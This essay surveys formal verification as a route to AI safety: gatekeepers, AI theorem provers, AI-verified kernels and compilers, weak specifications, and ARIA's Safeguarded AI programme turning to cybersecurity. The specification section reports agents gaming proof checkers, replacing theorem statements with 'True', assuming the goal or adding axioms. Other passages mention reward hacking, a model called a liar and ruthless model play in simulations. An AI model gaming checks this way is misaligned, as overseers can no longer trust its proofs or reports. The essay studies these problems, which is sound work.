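In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from the same theorem and reach the opposite conclusion. They stress that the theorem rules out checking an arbitrary AI system, and argue that developers should instead build systems from parts already proved safe, using only operations that preserve safety. Infinitely many systems can be built this way. They present their argument as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals.

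They also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because each run is a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. Undecidability is therefore not one of the obstacles to proving that a single run of a language model is harmless.

Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the network's outputs instead of checking every input. A *judge function* examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The system's final output therefore always passes the judge, whatever the network produces. This filter is a simple gatekeeper, and it depends just as heavily on someone writing a good judge.

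The guarantee can fail when developers run a model in a loop to make it an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time, so that the system eventually does better by stopping. The counter is safer because the penalty works only if the system tries to maximise its score.

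Halting is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful guarantee. A power-grid controller should never stop, and a system that always stops can still do harm before it does. Limiting how long programs may run also doesn't make checking them quick. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and, if any time is left, does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If programs may run for T steps, a gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on some of them, about as long as running them. A faster gatekeeper must sometimes return "don't know" or make mistakes.

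### The price in generality

A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program will therefore reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that for any such set of rules, there is a safe program about as long as the rules that they cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and takes the forbidden action, opening the safe, only if it finds one. Sound rules cannot certify the program, because it would then open the safe, so it never does. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related limit, that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case once the cases are complex enough. He takes this as a reason for each system to carry its own proof of safety.

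Engineers already accept this trade-off. The Linux kernel runs small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction may use. Pérez-Acle argues that a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes every program it must run and none it must refuse.

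How many safe programs a checker fails to approve depends on the programs and on the quality of the checker. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. For 98.2% of them, methods that never make a mistake could determine whether the program was safe. A much cruder rule, which accepts only programs that contain no forbidden instruction, did worse as programs grew. In a simple model of computation, it accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

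These programs are tiny, and an AI system might write programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper. This is dangerous if the gatekeeper relies on tests, because a program can run safely during the test and cause harm afterward. If the gatekeeper requires a proof of safety, the worst outcome is that it rejects a safe program.

Requiring a safety proof is therefore least restrictive where people can choose among many designs. Thousands of controller designs might each run a power grid well, and its operators need only one with a proof. The requirement is most restrictive for an agent that people want to run any program it thinks of, because the gatekeeper might have to refuse much of its harmless work. The theorems guarantee that the gatekeeper will refuse some harmless programs, but they don't establish how many of those would be useful.

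## AI systems that write and check proofs, 2020 to 2026

A gatekeeper that requires proofs must reject every program without one, so its usefulness depends on how much work a proof takes. The proposals of 2022 to 2024 assumed that AI systems would soon do most of that work. By late 2026 this had largely happened for mathematics and some kinds of software. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, but in 2026 two researchers directing AI agents verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days.

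### How a model learns to write proofs

Most of the progress came from a loop with three steps.

1. A language model receives a statement in the language of a proof assistant and writes a candidate proof.
2. A small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the ones that passed.

Suppose the statement to prove is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The model might first write that 2 + 4 = 6 and that 6 is even. The checker rejects this because it covers only one case. On another attempt, the model might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n), which the checker accepts. No person has to judge either attempt, so the loop can run millions of times.

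Wrong guesses therefore cost only computing time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of finding a correct proof within 300 attempts. Without a checker, somebody would have to pick out the few correct proofs from the hundreds of wrong ones.

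Splitting a theorem into smaller steps helps even more. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and the model proves each one in a tenth of its attempts. It would prove all ten in the same attempt only about once in ten billion attempts. If the checker can test each lemma separately, the model needs about 100 attempts on average, ten for each lemma. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) to split theorems this way.

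ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, gives another reason to train models on proofs. A model that earns rewards for passing tests can learn to write faulty code that passes them. A proof has to cover every case, so the reward is much harder to exploit, as long as the statement to be proved is the right one.

### From competition problems to open conjectures

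The language-model provers of 2020 to 2022 worked mainly on theorems from existing collections. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning with Lean checking its proofs, solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated the problems into Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems, rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025. Seed-Prover, the system that achieved the 99.6% score, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems with help from a separate geometry program.

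In 2026 AI systems moved on to unsolved problems. On 23 November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, that differ only in their signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With 20 rows, each formula has more than two billion billion terms. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand arithmetic steps, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

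*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean. The proof shows that Valiant was right that, as a matrix grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute its permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of its size. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof came with 440,000 lines of Lean.

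The next day OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of edges one must walk along to get between two corners of a many-sided shape. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that this number never exceeds the shape's number of faces minus its number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces in three dimensions, and no two of its corners are more than three edges apart. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that exceeds this limit by 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether any polynomial in the two numbers could serve as a limit. In a 57-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none can, and Lean accepted the proof.

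The cost of such results varies widely. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that in August an OpenAI model solved ten open problems, with machine-checked proofs, for about $2,000 of computing. A month later, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The Next Web.

A proof checker is still essential, even with models this strong. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, but only some had Lean proofs. In notes quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the others "could have issues".

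A proof checked in Lean establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may be narrower than the paper's claims. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof shows that one such space exists, while the six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. Mathematicians can spot such a difference fairly easily because a famous conjecture is short and they already agree on what it means, but few programs have such a clear specification.

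### Programs that come with proofs

Bursuc and colleagues, who include Max Tegmark, assembled 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean to measure how well language models could write programs together with proofs. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logic to an automatic solver, and the programmer supplies hints such as loop invariants. Verus verifies Rust programs, so its proofs must also account for details such as numbers too large for the computer to store. Lean usually requires the programmer to write out the proof in more detail.

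They tested nine models in 2025 and let each try most tasks five times.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The paper's abstract gives only the higher figures, which no single model achieved. The paper also reports that success at verifying finished Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the first figure is for one model and the second is for several combined. The best single model reached 89%, which is still rapid progress, though the tasks were small and most had solutions of fewer than 100 lines.

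*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (May 2026) reviewed results on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems. A specialised prover had completed 54.0% of the correctness proofs when given finished programs, while general reasoning models had completed at most 23.6%. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) found that ordinary coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, could outperform systems built specifically for proofs.

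By October, agents could also improve programs without breaking their guarantees. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents sped up 156 of 189 Lean programs and proved that each new version gave the same results as the old one. Such benchmarks mostly consist of single functions, though newer ones, such as VeriSoftBench, draw on whole code repositories.

### Larger systems verified in weeks

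*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides the best evidence that proofs now take less human work. It describes the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that universities use for teaching. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof and designed its main layers, and Claude Code agents wrote nearly all of it. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

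Their main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, and the system keeps working correctly after a power cut at any moment. The proof covers the exact bytes that the processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. During this work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it.

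The theorem does not guarantee any output, so a system that froze immediately would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 and showed that it does respond.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed agents that translated the core of the CompCert compiler, including its proofs, from Coq (now called Rocq) to Lean. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, only three gave technical direction, and most were about organising the work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person using many agents built a verified system, from the application down to a chip design, in five weeks.

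| Project | What people verified | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2009 | a new C compiler | about 3 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert4Lean, 2026 | a translation of CompCert's core | one expert, about 6 weeks |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code | two researchers, 102 days |

If both researchers worked on xv6 for all 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year on it, about a twentieth of the 11 person-years specific to seL4. The comparison is rough because the two proofs establish different properties, and because Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with a published model of the processor and a mature logic for concurrent programs. The comparison between the two CompCert projects is less fair, since the agents could work from every definition, theorem and proof in the original.

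The agents' proofs are long for the amount of code they cover. The xv6 development has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. This length matters little if only a machine reads the proofs.

Maintaining proofs now takes less work too. De Millo and colleagues had doubted in 1979 that a proof would still hold after the next revision of a program, and one new feature in seL4 had required about a person-year of proof work. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve their Lean compiler. The programs it compiled then ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, and the correctness theorem still held. The same model achieved only 2.3% with the Rocq version. This shows that an agent can change a verified compiler and keep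 its proof, but a single trial of each version is weak evidence that Lean is the better language for agents.

Experts still had to decide what to prove. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not fully understand a problem, agents spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers had to discard the work and start again with a more precise goal, and three parts of the project took three attempts. "AI with Authority" concludes that verification now saves more work than it requires, because a developer can accept code that nobody has read. This is plausible where the goal is clear, though its author had spent years building proof systems.

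### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a verified sorting program and writes the specification "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list has a valid one-line proof that it meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

The developer can add requirements to rule out such programs. For the input [3, 3, 1], these wrong outputs remain possible at each stage:

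| Specification | Wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same values as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| Each value also appears as often as in the input | none |

The last version is correct for numbers. But if the program sorts customers by surname, the specification does not determine which of two Smiths comes first, and the developer may care about the order.

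Experts can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require every common element to appear in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language.

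AI systems can create these gaps themselves. In the CompCert translation, a first audit found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Lean accepted these because "True" is a valid statement with a trivial proof. The audit preceded the main proof work, so the agents could restore the original statements before other proofs relied on them.

The xv6 project's crash-recovery theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about recovering a user's files. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished, and then they fixed it.

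Models also try to bypass the checker. Bursuc and colleagues had to block solutions that told the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove, or that rewrote the specification so that anything would satisfy it. One xv6 agent, unable to complete a proof because of an undetected bug, changed the kernel's code and added a new axiom. Developers can prevent most of this by locking the statement to be proved before the agent starts and listing every axiom the finished proof uses, but neither step helps if the original statement was wrong.

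### How people can check a specification

Lahiri argues that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only users know what they want. A request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. TiCoder, a program Lahiri helped develop, searches for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs, and the user picks the right output. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder's help. This is encouraging, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

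Lahiri also describes a way to score a specification before anyone writes the program. It starts from inputs with known correct outputs, which the specification should accept. Software then alters those outputs, and the score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. For the input [3, 3, 1], the correct output is [1, 3, 3], and the altered outputs might be [], [1, 3], [1, 1, 3] and [3, 1, 3]. The specification "in order" rejects only the last and scores 25%, while the full specification scores 100%. In one evaluation, this method exposed five faulty specifications that human reviewers had missed.

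The method requires someone to supply correct outputs, which is easy for a sorting program and much harder for an AI system that acts in the world. Like any test, it can also miss important mistakes.

A specification can also be long. The meaning of the main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, of which about 1,600 state what the system may do and most of the rest describe the machine around the processor. The official model of the processor adds 21,212 lines. Together, the definitions and the processor model are nearly four times as long as the kernel. The seL4 specification was shorter than its C code, but the seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked.

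Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the processor model that let one core restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. They also found an error in the software that translates the model into Lean. Neither error was in the proof checker, which supports Leroy's 2009 view that the definitions were a more delicate part of the trusted base than Coq.

The most impressive results so far come from areas where a good specification already existed. A compiler must preserve the meaning of the program it receives, a faster program must give the same answers as the slower one, and a famous conjecture has a fixed statement. Nobody has a similar reference for "harmless behaviour" against which to check an AI system. Automated proof has greatly weakened the old objection that verification takes too much labour, but it has made the objection about specifications more pressing, because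 agents can now produce proofs much faster than people can check what the theorems mean.

### Why cyberattacks increased the demand

Security gave people an immediate reason to want verified software. An attacker needs only one exploitable bug, so removing most of them may not be enough. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable bugs and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the developers remove half of the bugs, that chance is still 65%. If AI then raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining bug to 30%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 97%.

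Developers can also use AI to search for bugs, but they cannot know when they have found the last one. A proof can rule out an entire class of bugs. AI also increases the amount of code that needs protection. Google reported in 2025 that AI produced more than 30% of its new software, and Lahiri notes that developers increasingly accept such code with little or no review.

The danger is greatest for essential services. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. He proposed a formally verified firewall to protect them, and ARIA's programme made cybersecurity its first application area. A firewall suits formal verification because its requirements are fairly easy to specify, such as letting through only messages from approved senders.

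A buyer would still have to read the theorem as carefully as any other specification. The xv6 proof shows that one program cannot corrupt the kernel, but it does not rule out one program reading another's data, which is what many attackers want to do.

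## How the largest programme changed course, 2025 and 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the main attempt to turn the 2024 framework into working technology. It began with three strands. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, a new AI developer would train models to use those tools, and other teams would use the resulting gatekeepers in industry. By late 2026 only the tools strand was still close to the original plan.

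| | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | a language and software for world models, mainly of physical systems | a wider toolkit that also covers software, hardware and scientific models |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit developer | cancelled |
| Applications | gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials and telecoms | £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects |
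| Political aim | agreement to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | a society that can better withstand AI-assisted attacks |

### Cancelling the machine-learning strand

ARIA had planned to give the £18 million to an organisation with strong governance and security. ARIA says it offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals. As the deadline approached in late 2025, Dalrymple decided he would probably reject all the proposals.

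He explained why in ARIA's interview that November. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. So he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the skills that the new developer was supposed to create. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and the £18 million went to the tools strand.

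The forecast was right about proofs, since within a year two researchers had used a commercial coding agent to verify an operating-system kernel. A developer with £18 million would have struggled to keep up with companies that had far larger budgets. But the cancelled strand was the only part of the plan that would have given a capable AI system to an organisation chosen for its governance, and the programme now relies on models that companies train for their own purposes.

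In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann lists as an open question whether such models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The answer matters little for proofs but a lot for the world models and specifications she also wants AI systems to help people write.

### Dropping the physical applications

The applications strand had already started. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). A second phase was meant to build on their work in real industries. In early 2026 ARIA dropped that phase and moved the strand to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects finish.

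ARIA had wanted to show companies a much safer way to sell access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. A customer would get, for instance, a checked controller for a power grid instead of a model that would attempt almost any task. This could reduce the danger only if the most dangerous models were hard to get by other means. ARIA had thought that the riskiest "dual-use" AI, which has both harmless and harmful uses, might be kept from the public, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. If a gatekeeper refused a request, the user could now take it to another model.

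That is a good reason to stop treating gatekeepers as a way to control dangerous AI, but a weaker reason to stop building them for power grids, because a grid operator benefits from a reliable controller whatever other people can download. ARIA's other argument, that cybersecurity was more urgent and would give results sooner, better explains this part of the decision.

### A new director and a new thesis

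Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann in spring 2026 and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change as routine, since programme directors usually serve three years and he had served almost that long. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme. Her background suits the programme's turn to cybersecurity, although Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as the first demonstration before she became chief executive.

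In November, ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". Six months later, Ammann dropped the political half of that vision in his thesis and added a reason that ARIA had not given. He wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would work on "societal resilience" instead.

The new thesis has a broader technical aim. A power grid combines switches that are on or off, voltages that vary continuously, unpredictable weather and perhaps a neural network that controls some of the equipment. Engineers describe each of these in a separate mathematical language. Ammann wants a common foundation for combining such languages, including in cases where nobody knows the probabilities. She compares the ambition to that of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most modern databases.

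The software would work like a database that checks proofs. Suppose an AI agent tries to record that a firewall never forwards an unsigned message. The software would accept the statement only with a valid proof, so other agents could build on it without checking it again. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the software would keep both failed and successful attempts. Other teams are designing ways for people to inspect the assumptions and studying how those affected should agree on acceptable risks.

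In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that Dalrymple had defined in 2023, into a new area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the founding beliefs "still hold" and that the move affected no active funding. The new area also contains Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme that ARIA's *Funding* describes as building tools for AI agents to deal with one another securely. ARIA's vocabulary nevertheless suggests a change in emphasis. In 2024 ARIA promoted the work as a way to make AI safe, and by late 2026 it mostly spoke of trust, assurance and resilience.

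### Cybersecurity as the first test

The case for cybersecurity rests on how fast AI systems now find bugs. In the May 2026 call for proposals, Ammann notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that a later model found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders then have to install the fix, often on old systems that cannot go offline. Proofs would let defenders remove whole classes of bugs in advance.

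The letter acknowledges that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument" after decades of work. As a sign of change, it describes a team that used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify important software, and one independent "red team", which would attack it. The work runs in eight-week cycles.

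1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break every component.
3. In the last week, the blue teams study the results and choose a more ambitious target.

The budget shows that ARIA expects machines to do much of the work. A blue team typically has two to four people and may spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over the eight or so cycles between September 2026 and November 2027, a team could spend about £1.6 million on computing, roughly half of a typical award.

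The call includes a red team because the specification may be incomplete, the description of the attacker may leave out real methods of attack, and other assumptions may fail in use. This is more accurate than its earlier claim that an attacker has "nothing left" to find if a program provably stays within its specification. One week is a short time to find such gaps, even with AI tools and six weeks of observation; the attackers in HACMS had six weeks to break the rebuilt quadcopter.

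The call also excludes attacks that rely on badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, physical leaks of information or tricking employees. By its estimates, the remaining attacks cause 30 to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, and preventing them all would be worth a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide. That would require verifying much of the world's critical software, but the funded projects cover a few components.

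By late 2026 ARIA had awarded £22 million, slightly more than it first offered, to eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call remained open to more blue teams.

### What the teams have produced

The funded teams had mainly produced theory and groundwork by then. ARIA had funded 22 theory projects, which were supposed to combine their results into one dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the 22 as closed. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a thesis of several hundred pages was due in September 2026. There was also an early version of the proof database, called Kolm, designed to work with Lean.

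In April 2026 two of the programme's mathematicians, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a theoretical paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system will settle down. If engineers can build a certificate for a large system, such as a grid, from certificates for its parts, they don't have to search for one enormous function. The approach uses the assume-guarantee reasoning that Dalrymple had hoped would make large world models manageable.

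The most detailed report from industry concerns drug supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, then built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team was still working with companies to build and test products. This is useful preparation but far from the original goal of a gatekeeper that outperforms existing practice.

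The programme runs until the end of 2027, when it should deliver an open-source toolkit and verified components that have withstood the red team. Ammann expects the most important uses to come later, from people outside the programme. She has not ruled out another round of applications in 2027, and her long-term list still includes power grids, medical devices and transport.

### Why Dalrymple gave up on an agreement

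Dalrymple's original plan assumed that the leading powers would agree to use only safeguarded AI for a time. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he now considers such an agreement impossible because of China's drive to make its own advanced chips. While China depended on foreign chip-making machines, above all those from the Dutch company ASML, other countries could hope to limit how much AI it could train.

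In his 2024 game, with the payoffs he chose, a country should restrict itself to safe AI only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. A crash programme to remove the main limit on a rival's AI makes that confidence much harder to reach.

His own optimism also weakens the agreement. In the same game, each side gains by cheating if the risk of an accident with unrestricted AI is below about 34%, and he now puts the risk of catastrophe, a slightly different quantity, far lower. According to the podcast's introduction, he thinks the chance of a deal to slow down disappeared partly because alignment was going well. If so, the agreement would have been unstable even without China's chip programme, at least among governments that shared his estimate.

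He still thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict misuse, for example by keeping the most capable models behind filters instead of releasing their weights. He also has a new use for the proof tools. He expects both dangerous and well-behaved AI systems to become common, and wants the well-behaved ones to form a defensive coalition. Proofs would let members rely on one another's software without trusting whoever wrote it. However, members could not judge an AI system's motives from its proof that a program is correct, so the coalition would need some other way to keep out the dangerous ones.

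### His belief that models are becoming good

The coalition depends on a view that Dalrymple had rejected for most of the previous decade. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a January 2026 dialogue published by Vals, he described how his thinking changed. In about 2012 he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values, so he was not worried about AI. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol persuaded him that a machine could be a brilliant strategist without any wisdom. The language models of 2025 changed his mind again.

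Dalrymple argues that describing good values takes a great deal of information, perhaps billions of bits. Nobody could put that much into a reward formula, so a system trained from scratch on rewards alone would almost certainly end up with other goals. A language model, however, first learns from a vast body of human writing that contains this information. He thinks the model forms a fairly good idea of what it means to be good or wise from this writing. Developers can then write principles in ordinary language and have an AI system grade its own behaviour against them. He expects repeated rounds of this to make models steadily better, and describes current ones as "in the right basin", meaning that further development will probably carry them towards good values.

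He distrusts *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic checker decides whether an answer earns a reward. He calls OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar, blames this kind of training, and advises developers to stop using it. That advice is hard to reconcile with his earlier hope, in November 2025, that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's proof tools, since a proof checker is an automatic checker. The best defence is that a proof is much harder to fake than a passed test, but he makes no exception for proofs in his later advice.

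His estimates of the danger have fallen sharply. According to the podcast, his probability of catastrophe was between 70 and 80% in 2022. In January 2026 he spoke of a 5 to 8% risk, which he called "unacceptable", and in the podcast interview later that year he said the risk was below 5%. The remaining risk includes an engineered disease, a military first strike and the possibility that he is wrong about models becoming wise.

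These figures are not directly comparable with other people's, because Dalrymple counts fewer outcomes as catastrophes. He considers it certain that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI systems, and does not think this is necessarily bad. He told Vals that keeping recognisably human institutions in control of the distant future was an "anti-goal". Many people who worry about AI would count a permanent loss of human control among the worst outcomes.

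### The replies to Dalrymple

In another dialogue that January, Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, sharply disagreed with Dalrymple about whether there is a natural concept of good that different minds would all discover. Dalrymple's disagreement with Yudkowsky depends on a similar question. Dalrymple believes that moral truths exist independently of human opinion and that capable minds will tend to find them. If he is wrong, a system has no particular reason to become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

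Vals raised an objection common among people close to MIRI, that what people come to value depends on the order in which they learn and argue about things. On this view, even many well-meaning AI systems would not know how to combine everyone's wishes into a good future. Dalrymple replied that he expects people's values to converge if they reflect for long enough. Vals was also wary of basing unusual decisions on an unusual theory, since Dalrymple's ethics draws on ideas about simulated universes, and those ideas have no record of practical success.

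The evidence is hard to interpret. Dalrymple relies heavily on private conversations in which he tests whether a new model seems wise, and he admits that he cannot pass this evidence on to others. The podcast's introduction, written by the AI model Claude Fable 5, points out that a model would give wise answers whether it had good values or had merely learned to imitate what thoughtful people approve of. This is a serious weakness, because a model can know what people mean by "good" without being motivated by it, which is why Yudkowsky and colleagues distrusted good behaviour in tests.

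Some model behaviour also counts against Dalrymple. Claude models played ruthlessly in simulated businesses run by the company Andon Labs, while OpenAI's models behaved well. Dalrymple thinks this happened because Anthropic had told its models during training that breaking the rules of certain tests was acceptable, which taught them to treat tests as games. He may be right, but that would also mean an ordinary training decision can have a bad effect that its developers did not intend.

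The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked about reliability. If a model betrays its users in one long task out of 1,000, a million such tasks would bring 1,000 betrayals. Dalrymple proposes spreading decisions among many agents, ideally with between five and 31 centres of power. If five agents vote and each goes wrong independently once in 1,000 decisions, a majority goes wrong about once in 100 million. But five copies of one model could all go wrong in the same situations, and the majority would then still go wrong once in 1,000 decisions. He therefore wants the agents to differ in their instructions, cultures and weights. Even so, different companies train their models on much the same text, so their failures may not be independent.

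The programme does not depend on Dalrymple being right that models are becoming good. Ammann's call for proposals states that using AI to find proofs "does not require trust in AI", and neither the cancellation nor the new thesis cites that belief.

### Success, surrender or bad politics

AI systems learned to write proofs sooner than ARIA expected, and there is immediate demand for them in security, so the change can be seen as a response to early success. But most of this progress came from AI companies and from researchers using their models. ARIA's own toolkit is not due until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a success.

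Dalrymple says the politics failed but the engineering remained sound. He is right about the politics, since no government had agreed to restrict powerful AI to gatekeepers and ARIA no longer expected one to do so in time. His claim about the engineering remains untested, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and the second phase of physical applications before anyone had run a power grid or a supply chain through a gatekeeper. The cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can produce large proofs and whether organisations will adopt the results, but they will reveal little about whether people can model the physical world well enough for a guarantee, which was the critics' main doubt.

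The documents best support a less flattering account, that ARIA gave up its original safety strategy and kept the tools. That strategy was to control what powerful AI systems could do by making gatekeepers the normal way to run them. Verified software instead protects particular targets from unrestricted AI systems. It blocks some attacks on computers, but it does not stop an AI system from manipulating people or helping someone design a disease. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what governments and engineers think is possible, so the original strategy could return, but the programme no longer depends on it.

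MIRI abandoned its main research programme in 2020 because its own progress had been too slow, whereas ARIA changed course because AI companies had progressed faster than it expected. Both organisations thought they had too little time to complete their original plans.
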